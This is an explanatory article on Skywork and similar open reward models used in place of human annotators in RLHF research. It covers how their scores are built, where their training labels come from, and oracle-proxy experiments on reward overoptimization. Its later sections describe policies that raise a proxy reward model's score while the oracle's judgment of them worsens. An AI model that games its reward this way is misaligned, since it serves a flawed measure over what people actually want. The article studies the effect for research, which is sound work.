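# Skywork and similar reward models as stand-ins for human preference in RLHF research: what their scores measure, their biases and their limits

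## What is a reward model, and what does its score mean?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is higher for responses that people are more likely to prefer. Developers train it on many thousands of comparisons in which an annotator chooses between two responses to the same prompt. Reward models came into wide use through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3, a system that continued text, into one that followed instructions.

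Some developers publish their reward models for anyone to download. A prominent example is the Skywork family, from Skywork AI, part of the company Kunlun. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) introduced two models, with 8 and 27 billion parameters, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) added eight more, ranging from 0.6 to 8 billion. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, often use such models instead of asking people. How reasonable this is depends on what the score means, which in turn depends on how developers produce it.

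### RLHF in outline

RLHF starts from a language model that can already answer questions. Developers get one by fine-tuning a text-completion model on examples of good answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts this as the first step. The part that involves preferences comes next and has three steps of its own.

The developers first collect preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that set the standard recipe, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to do this. Each contractor ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Comparing responses is far less tedious for annotators than writing example answers themselves, as Yu, Wan and colleagues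 (2025) point out in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

The developers then fit a reward model to the pairs. Finally they train the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of policy, to write responses that score higher. The policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. A penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, so that training maximizes

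average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's. It is the logarithm of how many times more likely a response has become, averaged over the responses the policy now writes, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was trained on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

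No person judges responses during that last step. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts for it and no human labels, so the contractors' judgment influenced the policy only through the reward model, which extrapolated from the pairs they had ranked.

### Why researchers replace the annotators

Human labels are expensive. Lambert puts the data budgets that open research groups could not afford at $100,000 to $1 million. Labels are also slow to gather. Ouyang and colleagues screened and trained their contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. A second team that repeats the process will get somewhat different labels, because labelers often disagree. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a separate group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

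For research, the noise in human preference labels is a bigger problem than their cost, because experiments often look for small effects. It takes about 2,500 comparisons to put a 52% win rate two standard errors from an even split. A study that tracks a policy through training needs a measurement like that at every checkpoint, on new, unlabelled responses. A reward model can score those responses in seconds, and it gives the same text the same score each time.

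Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave this as their reason for leaving people out of the experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as the oracle, treating its scores as the truth. They then trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the oracle's labels and optimized the policy against the proxy. Papers often call the oracle the "gold" reward model, but in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) the gold reward stands for human preferences themselves, which nobody observes directly.

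Optimizing against a reward model does not require reinforcement learning. Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues give the resulting KL divergence from that policy as log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for N = 16 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000. Even selection as strong as picking the best of 1,000 responses therefore stays close to what the policy would have written anyway.

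### From comparisons to a single number

The Skywork models are scalar reward models, which return one number in one pass, without written reasoning. Each is a modified language model. An ordinary language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes for each token a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Its final layer turns that list into a score for every token that could come next. To make a reward model, developers replace the final layer with a much smaller one, the reward head, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's list. Liu and colleagues did this to two existing chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B. The reward head starts with random weights, so any meaning its scores have comes from training on preference pairs.

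Preference pairs contain no scores, only picks. The link between the two is an assumption about how picks arise, usually the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It holds that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

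Suppose response A scores 5 and response B scores 3. The difference is 2, so the model predicts that an annotator will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2)), which is about 88%, or odds of about 7.4 to 1. The predicted probability is 50% for a difference of 0, 73% for a difference of 1, and 98% for a difference of 4.

Training adjusts the network so that the picks actually recorded become as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

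loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the annotator picked A in the example, the loss is 0.13. If the annotator picked B, the loss is 2.13, and the resulting correction is about seven times as strong. Labels that contradict the model's prediction therefore change the scores much more than labels that match it.

An 88% forecast predicts the choices of whoever labelled the training pairs, which for the 2024 Skywork models were mostly other models. It estimates how often they would pick a response, not how much better that response is. For example, nearly everyone will choose the copy of a text with its one typo corrected, so the score difference should be large even though the improvement is small. Similarly, a difference of zero could mean that annotators have no preference between two responses, or that they are evenly split and hold firm, opposite views.

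The Bradley-Terry assumption may be wrong. Under Bradley-Terry, if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 1, A must beat C by 3, so the model can't represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Yu and colleagues note that it may not match how people choose, and list alternatives, most developed for control tasks such as robotics. But Bradley-Terry has held up so far for scoring text. Liu and colleagues tried seven other losses on the Gemma model and measured the results on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether the better of two responses gets the higher score. None beat the Bradley-Terry loss, which scored 93.8, though several came within half a point, too close to say much about which is best.

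### The missing zero

Take the two scores from the example, 5 and 3, and subtract 17 from each. They become −12 and −14. The difference is still 2, the predicted chance is still 88%, and the loss is still 0.13. The same holds for any constant c:

(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

Adding a constant to a reward model's scores doesn't change how well they fit the training data, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They state that equivalent functions predict identical preferences and lead to the same optimal policy in training with a KL penalty. The policy is the same because adding an equal amount to the reward for every possible response to a prompt doesn't make any response better relative to the others.

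Reward model scores have no natural zero. We can't tell whether a response that scores 5 is good, or even above average, without knowing how other responses to the same prompt score. We also can't compare scores across prompts. If an answer about tax law scores 7 and a poem scores 4, the gap may reflect an offset between the two prompts that training does nothing to correct.

Researchers usually set the zero point of the scores by hand. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0, and Gao and colleagues shifted theirs so that the untrained policy averaged 0. Shifting every score by the same constant makes charts easier to read but leaves the offsets between prompts unchanged. When researchers compare two policies on the same prompts, each prompt's offset appears in both averages and cancels, but the offsets don't cancel when the averages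 come from different prompts. Latham and Moharrami (2026) observe in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that guaranteeing a group a minimum level of reward has no meaning until someone fixes the zero point.

One of the losses that Liu and colleagues tested does set a fixed zero point. It scores each response separately, pushing chosen responses above zero and rejected ones below it. This loss had the lowest RewardBench score, at 87.6 against 93.8. That is perhaps unsurprising, because the rejected response in one pair can easily be better than the chosen response in another, and RewardBench doesn't measure whether zero is meaningful.

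The size of a point is less arbitrary than the location of zero, because it affects the model's predictions. Doubling every score would turn the difference of 2 into 4 and the forecast of 88% into 98%, which can be checked against the labels. But the size of a point is only as reliable as those labels. Gao and colleagues always labeled the response with the higher oracle score as preferred, however close the scores were, and later had to rescale their proxy models' scores because such labels don't reflect any uncertainty. One-point gains on different reward models are therefore not comparable. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the scores.

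### Judges, generative reward models and implicit rewards

Scalar models are one of several kinds of reward model. An LLM judge is a general language model that a researcher prompts to compare or grade responses, without special training. A generative reward model also gives its judgment in words, usually after written reasoning, but its developers have trained it to judge. Liu and colleagues group the two together and say they offer more nuanced and interpretable assessments. Readers can check written reasoning, unlike a lone score, but generating it takes far more computation than a scalar model's single pass. A judge that compares responses two at a time can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible when each response has a single score.

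On RewardBench in October 2024, the larger Skywork model scored 93.8, the best generative reward model scored 92.7 (a figure the benchmark's maintainers had not verified), and GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 86.7. General language models have improved a lot since then, so the gap between them and trained reward models may have changed in size or even direction.

For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, researchers also use outcome reward models, which estimate the chance that a solution ends in the right answer, and process reward models, which grade each step of the reasoning. Both are trained on labels of correctness, whereas a Bradley-Terry model is trained only on which response somebody picked.

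The remaining kind involves no separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that best trades score against KL divergence has a known form: it multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solved this for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × log(policy(y | x) / start(y | x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt x

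That last term is very hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry formula and the policy can be trained directly on preference pairs. This method, direct preference optimization (DPO), works only because preferences don't determine where the reward scale's zero lies. The remaining term on the right-hand side is the implicit reward, which can be computed for any DPO-trained model by comparing its probabilities with those of the model it started from. With β at 0.5, a response that training has made 55 times as likely has an implicit reward of 2. An implicit reward of zero means that training left the response's probability unchanged, whether the response was good or bad. Liu and colleagues report that implicit rewards generally do worse at judging responses than models built for that purpose.

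## Whose judgments do the Skywork models reproduce?

Most of the labels used to train the Skywork models came from other models. The rest came from people and written rules, in proportions that differ between the 2024 and 2025 generations. The sources are much easier to trace for the 2024 models because Skywork published their training data.

### The 80,000 pairs of 2024

Liu and colleagues trained the first two Skywork models on 81,973 preference pairs, all from public datasets.

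| Source | Pairs | Share | Who wrote the responses | What decided the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie (four datasets) | 59,539 | 72.6% | Llama 3 and 3.1 models | Scores from ArmoRM, another reward model |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10.4% | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 8.8% | People and six language models | Helpfulness ratings by people |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8.2% | Eight language models | A rule, applied to labels listed as human |

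Llama chat models, rather than people, wrote the questions in the Magpie datasets. Given only the opening of a user's turn, such a model will write a plausible question, which it can then answer. ArmoRM scored five answers to each question. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen response, and the lowest-scoring became the rejected one. Skywork's training therefore rewarded agreement with ArmoRM in nearly three quarters of the pairs.

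According to *Skywork-Reward-V2*, ArmoRM's developers trained it on Preference 700K, a collection of about 700,000 pairs from eight sources. Liu and colleagues report that language models wrote about 90% of the responses in that collection, and that more than half of its annotations came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The score a 2024 Skywork model gives an algebra solution is therefore based largely, through ArmoRM, on the judgments of two OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

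ArmoRM's scores also determined which Magpie pairs went into the set. Liu and colleagues started with about 378,000 pairs, 93% of them from Magpie. They ranked the Magpie pairs by the average ArmoRM score of the two responses, then kept the top 30% in mathematics, the top 30% in coding and the top 10% of everything else. ArmoRM often scored answers from the small Llama 3 8B higher than those from the 70B models. Liu and colleagues suspected a rating bias, so they subtracted 0.1 from the scores of the 8B dataset and 0.05 from those of the older 70B dataset, which put the datasets in the order they thought right. They didn't search for the best offsets. The final set included 42 of the 8B dataset's roughly 98,000 pairs.

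Relying on ArmoRM for the labels is consistent with correcting its scores by hand for the selection, because the correction affected only comparisons between questions, where a reward model's scores are unreliable anyway. It never changed which of two responses counted as chosen.

The selection favoured mathematics, which accounts for 29,657 of the Magpie pairs, or half of them and 36% of the whole training set. ArmoRM's scores decided the labels in those pairs, without an answer key. Only 794 Magpie pairs involve creative writing and 330 involve role play. I expect the 2024 models to be less dependable judges of stories than of algebra because their training data included so few stories.

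Liu and colleagues list people as the annotators for the remaining 13,930 pairs, about 17% of the set. Few of these labels, if any, come from a person choosing directly between two responses. HelpSteer2's annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response with the higher helpfulness rating was labeled as chosen, but the WildGuardMix pairs were made differently.

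### Refusals by rule

WildGuardMix is a safety dataset with labels for whether each prompt is harmful or benign and whether each response refuses or complies. Liu and colleagues used these labels to build preference pairs, preferring the refusal when the prompt is harmful and the compliant response when it is benign. For example, a refusal to explain how to make a bomb ranks above a response that gives the instructions.

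Few people would disagree with either example. But people disagree about whether an assistant should answer a borderline request, such as a question about drug doses, and the rule sets the label by how the prompt was marked. A high score from a Skywork model for a refusal is therefore weak evidence that users would have preferred it.

Liu and colleagues also filtered these pairs with their own model. An early version, trained on the other datasets, already handled ordinary prompts well, so they kept only the pairs with adversarial prompts, which are written to be hard to classify. Training on all the adversarial pairs harmed the model's general performance more than it improved safety. They then kept only the pairs that the early model had judged correctly, which improved safety with almost no loss elsewhere. According to Skywork's model card for version 0.2, the 27B model did this scoring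 for both released models. The final training set therefore excluded every pair on which the early model disagreed with the rule. Pairs selected this way can strengthen judgments the model already makes, but they do little to correct its errors.

### Labels against loss functions

The full results of Liu and colleagues' loss comparison roughly show how much the choice of labels matters compared with the choice of training formula. Below, d is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, and m, γ and T are constants that the developers set.

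| Loss | Formula or description | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | −log sigmoid(d) | 93.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with temperature | −log sigmoid(d / T) | 93.7 |
| Focal | Bradley-Terry loss × (1 − sigmoid(d))^γ | 93.6 |
| Focal with penalty | Bradley-Terry loss with a different weight, meant to discourage near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge | max(0, m − d) | 93.3 |
| Tempered log | Bradley-Terry with a power function in place of the logarithm | 92.9 |
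| Margin mean squared error | (d − m)² | 92.3 |
| Cross-entropy | Scores each response separately | 87.6 |

The temperature version should change only the units of the score, since a model can undo T by multiplying all its scores by T. Its 0.1-point deficit is therefore a hint of how much of the variation in the table is noise. Cross-entropy, the one real outlier, has a low average mostly because it scored 74.9 on ordinary chat. It had the best result on safety (94.0).

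Changing the data had a larger effect. The same Gemma model scored 88.1 when trained on Preference 700K, 92.6 on the unfiltered 378,000 pairs and 93.8 on the final set. Most of the improvement came in a category of deliberately tricky comparisons, where the score rose from 71.7 to 91.4. *Skywork-Reward-V2* later compared the 2024 Gemma model with versions that other developers had trained using modified losses. It found that the original still had the best average over seven benchmarks, but cautioned that this holds for one series of models.

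After the release, Liu and colleagues used manual inspection and several language models to cut the set further, to 66,000 pairs, and the Gemma model's score rose to 96.3. They did not release the new models, partly because they couldn't tell whether the higher score reflected a better reward signal or overfitting to the benchmark.

### How Skywork built the V2 data

For the second generation, Skywork gathered 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources and named the collection SynPref-40M. Language models wrote at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs. The original labels varied in quality, so the developers built a two-stage pipeline to decide which to keep.

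Human annotators took part in the first stage, which started with version 0.2 of the 2024 pairs and expanded the set over eight rounds to about a million. Language models first wrote a profile of each pair, covering the type of task, how objective and how controversial the comparison was, what a good response would need, and a guideline for labelling it. The annotators then checked the profile and labelled part of the data. They had to search the web for factual questions, and they had an assistant run code. They could also consult assistants such as GPT-4o and Claude, but the protocol forbade them to leave the decision entirely to a language model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* calls the resulting labels "gold".

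Each round then went as follows:

1. The developers trained a reward model on "silver" labels, which came from language models, and tested it on the gold pairs.
2. For each gold pair they took the probability p that the reward model gave to the human label and fetched similar pairs from the unverified pool. They fetched up to eight if the model had the pair wrong (p of 0.5 or less), and otherwise up to 8 × (1 − p), rounded up. A correct forecast of 60% brought in four new pairs, and one of 88% only one.
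3. A panel of LLM judges labelled the new pairs. Each judge saw up to eight similar gold pairs as examples and voted several times, and the developers combined the votes within and across judges. These labels joined the silver set.

The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human annotators. A pair stayed if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with its original label. Otherwise the LLM judges decided, again with gold pairs as examples. For a second filter, the developers trained a separate reward model on the human-verified pairs alone. This filter accepted a pair if its original label agreed with the new model and with either the LLM judges or the best first-stage model, which added about 5 million pairs. The whole pipeline left 26 million pairs.

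*Skywork-Reward-V2* calls the model trained on human-verified pairs the "gold reward model", which can be confusing because experiments like that of Gao and colleagues use the same name for the oracle. Skywork's gold reward model filters training data and isn't among the eight released models. When a researcher reports using a Skywork model as the gold reward model, they mean that they used one of the released models as the oracle.

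According to the paper, people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final data, or under 2%. The true figure may be much lower. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's own authors, produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That comes to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, or less than 0.5% of the pairs.

### What the people contributed

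Skywork's ablations suggest that this small part mattered most. In the first round, the developers added public pairs to the starting data. Filtering these pairs with LLM judges alone improved the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering by people improved it by 2.3. Giving the judges similar human-labelled pairs as examples added 0.9 points. The gap was wider after eight rounds, when a version of the pipeline without human labels averaged about 74, compared with 83 for the full version.

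In another ablation, however, the same annotators labelled three batches of pairs, with more help each time, and the developers compared the resulting reward models with a starting score of 71.0. The score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 when they also had the profiles written by language models, and by 3.2 under the full protocol, which included search engines and AI assistants. The batches differed in quality by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain could easily reflect no real improvement. Human curation helped a lot, but mainly because people checked answers with tools. Their unaided choices, which are what people usually mean by "human preferences", added little.

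The gold labels support the same conclusion. The developers relabelled the gold pairs by several methods and counted how often each method's label matched the original.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

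*Skywork-Reward-V2* presents this as evidence that guided language models label well. I think it also shows how far the gold labels are from unaided human choice, since people working without AI tools reproduced them less often than the guided models did. The setup explains part of the guided models' lead, because the gold annotators had used similar assistants and the examples came from the gold set. Checked labels are surely better than quick picks for code and factual questions, but it is less clear what there is to check for tone or humour.

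The pipeline also favours comparisons with a clear answer. The developers estimate that about three quarters of the pairs are objective and that information seeking and coding make up 73%. Annotators worked on objective, uncontroversial pairs first and discarded those they couldn't decide. The developers chose this approach because, in early, unpublished tests, reward models trained on pairs with opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as text format. They acknowledge that their protocol may miss minority preferences. The second stage probably adds to this problem, because a pair that reflects an unusual taste is likely to contradict the gold reward model and may then be removed.

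The developers compared several dozen public datasets by training the same kind of reward model on each. One dataset contained 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the one they like. The model trained on these votes predicted other Arena votes better than any of the other models, with 69.4% accuracy. But it averaged only 61.7 across all seven benchmarks, while the model trained on the best dataset averaged 69.4. The votes were a poor guide to most of what the benchmarks test, such as correctness. A developer who selects data to maximize the average will therefore tend to move away from what Arena visitors like.

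### The versions, and which data are public

Skywork released two generations of text reward models and one model that also takes images. Wang, Wang and colleagues (*Skywork-VL Reward*, 2025) built the multimodal model by adding a reward head to a 7B vision-language model from the Qwen family.

| Released | Models | Preference pairs used |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 8B | 81,973 |
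| October 2024 (version 0.2) | The same two, retrained | About 77,000 |
| May 2025 (VL) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Multimodal pairs |
| July 2025 (V2) | Llama 3.1 8B; Llama 3.2 1B and 3B; Qwen3 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B | 26 million |
| July 2025 (V2, experimental) | Llama 3.1 8B-40M | 40 million, about a third with labels flipped |

Version 0.2 leaves out 4,957 Magpie pairs whose prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Papers often refer only to "the Skywork reward model", which could mean any row of this table. These models can differ in the size of their scores as well as in the labels they were trained on. In Skywork's documentation, the same correct answer to a school arithmetic problem scores 0.6 with the 27B model of version 0.2, 13.7 with the 8B model and 23.0 with the V2 model built on Llama 3.1 8B.

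The training data for the experimental 40M model include the 14 million pairs that the pipeline had rejected, with chosen and rejected swapped. This assumes that a rejected label is usually backwards, which has some support. In a sample of pairs that the two reward models had flipped, people agreed with the new label 92% of the time. The model also has the highest benchmark average of the eight, 88.6 compared with 85.8 for the ordinary 8B version. But the developers write that they lacked the resources to examine the flipped pool rigorously, and the project page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* recommends the model only for research and other non-production use. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Zhilin Wang, 2025) found signs that the model had overfitted one of the benchmarks.

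Outsiders can't settle that question because Skywork apparently hasn't published the V2 data. Zhilin Wang noted in July 2025 that the team had no plans to release it. In April 2026 the project page listed the same eight models, with no dataset or successor. As of May 2026, requests for the dataset on the Hugging Face page for *Skywork-Reward-V2* had no visible reply. Licensing is not an obvious obstacle, since the developers chose sources whose terms allow redistribution. Anyone can inspect the individual pairs behind a 2024 model's scores, but for V2 outsiders have only the developers' summary statistics.

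### A small family

Researchers sometimes check a result by scoring it with a second reward model. This is a good check only if the two models make different mistakes, and many open reward models are closely related. *Skywork-Reward-V2* examined the top 20 models on RewardBench and found that 16 shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Many were derivatives of the 2024 Skywork models or were trained on the 80,000 pairs. The V2 models are also related, because their pipeline started from the same pairs and drew on Preference 700K, the collection used for ArmoRM, although it replaced many of the labels.

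Skywork's own tests suggest that adding a second, closely related reward model helps little. The developers used different reward models to choose which public preference pairs to keep and which to flip, then asked people whether they agreed. People agreed with 72% of the pairs kept using the 2024 Gemma model and 61% of those flipped. With the Llama model, the figures were 69% and 57%. Using both models together gave 71% and 60%, slightly worse than the Gemma model alone. The two models have different base models and sizes, but they were trained on the same 81,973 pairs, and shared errors are the most likely reason that combining them didn't help.

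## How do experiments use a reward model in place of people?

A reward model can replace people in three parts of an RLHF experiment. It can label the preference pairs used to train a policy or a proxy reward model. It can score the finished policy. It can also serve as a fixed ground truth to compare with a weaker proxy, so researchers can measure how much optimizing the proxy makes the policy worse by that standard.

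In most of the experiments below, the same reward model supplies the training labels and scores the result. A study could instead train on human labels and use a Skywork model only for scoring, or train on a Skywork model's labels and ask people to judge the result.

### The design step by step

Most later experiments follow the one that Gao and colleagues ran in 2022 with GPT-3 models. It went as follows:

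1. Choose an oracle. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from Ouyang and colleagues.
2. Draw pairs of responses to the same prompt from the policy.
3. Label each pair with the oracle. They made 100,000 labelled pairs and held back a tenth for testing.
4. Train a proxy on the labels. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
5. Optimize the policy against the proxy, with reinforcement learning or best-of-N. The oracle's scores play no part in this step.
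6. Score the policy's responses with the oracle at many stages of the optimization, and plot that score against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

If the proxy copied the oracle perfectly, there would be no difference between them to study, so researchers usually choose an oracle much larger than the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* pairs a 70-billion-parameter oracle with proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) justify the size difference in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* by noting that human preferences can be more complex than a learning system can represent.

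Researchers can label each pair by a fixed rule, always marking the higher-scoring response as chosen, or draw the label at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so that a response with a two-point lead is chosen about 88% of the time. On average, random labels reflect the size of the score gap, which the fixed rule discards, but some of them contradict the oracle's ranking. Gao and colleagues tried random labels, got noisier results and kept the fixed rule.

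A reward model that labels by a fixed rule is far more consistent than any group of people. A method that needs 50,000 perfectly consistent labels would probably need more labels if people supplied them.

Some experiments use DPO without a separate proxy, which combines steps 4 and 5. The oracle still labels the pairs and scores the result.

The horizontal axis in step 6 is easiest to understand for best-of-N. Take N = 16 and a response that scores higher than a share u of everything the starting policy writes. It wins only if the other 15 responses all score lower, which has probability u^15, and it had 16 chances to be drawn. Best-of-16 therefore makes it 16 × u^15 times as likely as before. The very best responses become 16 times as likely, while a median response becomes about 2,000 times less likely. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over the winning responses:

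KL = log 16 − 15/16 = 2.773 − 0.938 ≈ 1.84 nats

(A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms.) Researchers can calculate this value from N alone, but for reinforcement learning they have to use the policy's responses to estimate the KL divergence.

### What a controlled comparison identifies

Suppose two training methods start from the same policy and use the same prompts and the same number of labels from the same oracle. If one ends with a higher oracle score, by more than the variation between repeated runs, the method must be the cause. This is much harder to establish with human annotators, because their labels are expensive and differ from one group of annotators to the next.

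The oracle also gives the experiment a known target. In ordinary RLHF, researchers can't look up a response's true reward, so they can't tell exactly how wrong the reward model is. Here they can compute the oracle's score for any response, including strange ones that appear only late in training, and compare it with the proxy's. If the oracle is an open model such as Skywork's, other groups can rerun the experiment with the same oracle years later, which isn't guaranteed with a model that a company offers only through its own servers.

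Such a comparison shows which method scores higher with this oracle, on these prompts and with these policies. That is the right measure of which method learns a labeller's preferences from the fewest labels. It doesn't show whether the oracle judges the responses correctly, or whether people would benefit from them. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that labels may not match what people really want. They also warn that results from synthetic labels may not hold for human ones, for instance because reward models resemble one another. A proxy may learn another language model's preferences more easily than a person's.

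### The curves

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average oracle score to 0 and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. They found that the oracle's score R follows one curve for each kind of optimization:

best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

Roughly, α determines how fast the score rises and β how soon it starts to fall. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β), at a height of α²/(4β), and returns to zero at d = α/β, which is four times the KL divergence of the peak. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, for example, the oracle's score peaks at a KL divergence of about 1.56, or best-of-12. At a divergence of 6.25, or roughly best-of-1,400, the policy is no better than at the start, even though the proxy's score has kept rising. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls more gradually.

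Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trial and error, and the one for reinforcement learning can't hold near the starting point, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-N formula, which they chose using values of N up to 1,000, still fitted the results when they later extended the experiment to N = 60,000, a KL divergence of about 10.

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 pairs, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger proxies allowed a higher peak oracle score. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on proxy size. These regular patterns let Gao and colleagues predict the best oracle score that a proxy of a given size would reach.

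More data helped too, though less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Beyond that, all improved, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Using four times as many pairs raised the oracle's score substantially, while training on the same pairs four times instead of once made no difference.

More surprisingly, Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, although the larger one started higher and gained less from optimization. A penalty on KL divergence, which is standard in RLHF, didn't improve the oracle score at any given divergence and only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. They caution that the penalty result may depend heavily on their training settings, and they tested only two policy sizes.

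KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different kinds of optimization. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same oracle score, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the oracle's score nor the proxy's. When Gao and colleagues plotted the oracle's score against the proxy's instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak oracle score.

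Why does the oracle's score fall at all? Selection on noise explains only part of the shortfall. If the proxy's score is the oracle's score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, each extra proxy point brings

Var(oracle) / (Var(oracle) + Var(noise))

points of oracle score. If the noise has a quarter of the variance of the oracle's scores, each proxy point is worth 0.8 oracle points. The policy then gains less than the proxy predicts, but it never gets worse. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline mainly to the policy moving beyond the kind of text on which the proxy learned to imitate the oracle.

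Later work has extended the curves in two directions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's win rates in place of an oracle's score. The formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* combines data and optimization in one law, in which performance is roughly proportional to

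√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence. Once K is large enough, only more data helps, and it helps slowly: going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by about 12%. This formula flattens out where the best-of-N curve of Gao and colleagues turns down.

### Getting more from each label

Two experiments used the 8B Skywork model from 2024 in place of human annotators to test ways of choosing which responses to label. These methods were meant to reach a given quality with fewer annotations.

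Researchers usually draw both responses in a pair from the current policy. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) does this only half the time. Otherwise, it draws one response from a version of the policy pushed further in the direction training has already taken, and the other from a version pulled back towards the starting model. The label is then direct evidence of whether that direction is a good one. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation as the usual method, but labelling it costs the same.

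Feng and colleagues compared PILAF with three other ways to choose a pair of responses. They used Llama 3.1 8B as the policy and took prompts from HH-RLHF, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset with 161,000 training prompts. The Skywork model labelled the pairs under the Bradley-Terry assumption and scored the trained policies on about 8,550 test prompts. For the results in the table, DPO training took place in rounds, with a large batch of new labels before each.

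| How the pair was chosen | Mean oracle score | KL divergence | Score − 0.1 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
| One from the current policy, one from the starting model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF had the highest score and the best balance of score and divergence, though not the lowest divergence. It reached the other methods' final scores about halfway through training. Feng and colleagues say in their introduction that this saves over 40% of annotation and computing costs, and in their results they describe the saving as around 40% less training time.

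PILAF's lead of 0.36 points over ordinary sampling is modest. If every response improved by exactly that much, then under the Bradley-Terry model the oracle would prefer PILAF's response 59% of the time. When Feng and colleagues collected new labels at every training step instead of in rounds, the lead shrank to 0.08 points (−4.88 against −4.96). PILAF's advantage in that setting was that its policy moved less to reach about the same score, with a KL divergence of 15.4 compared with 21.5.

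Liu, Chen and colleagues developed SEA ("sample-efficient alignment"), which trains 20 small reward models on the labels collected so far. These models share one frozen language model. For each prompt, the policy generates 20 candidate responses. The first response in the pair is the one scored highest by a randomly chosen reward model. To target the most uncertain comparison, SEA then picks the candidate whose predicted chance of beating the first varies most across the 20 models. The oracle labels the resulting pair.

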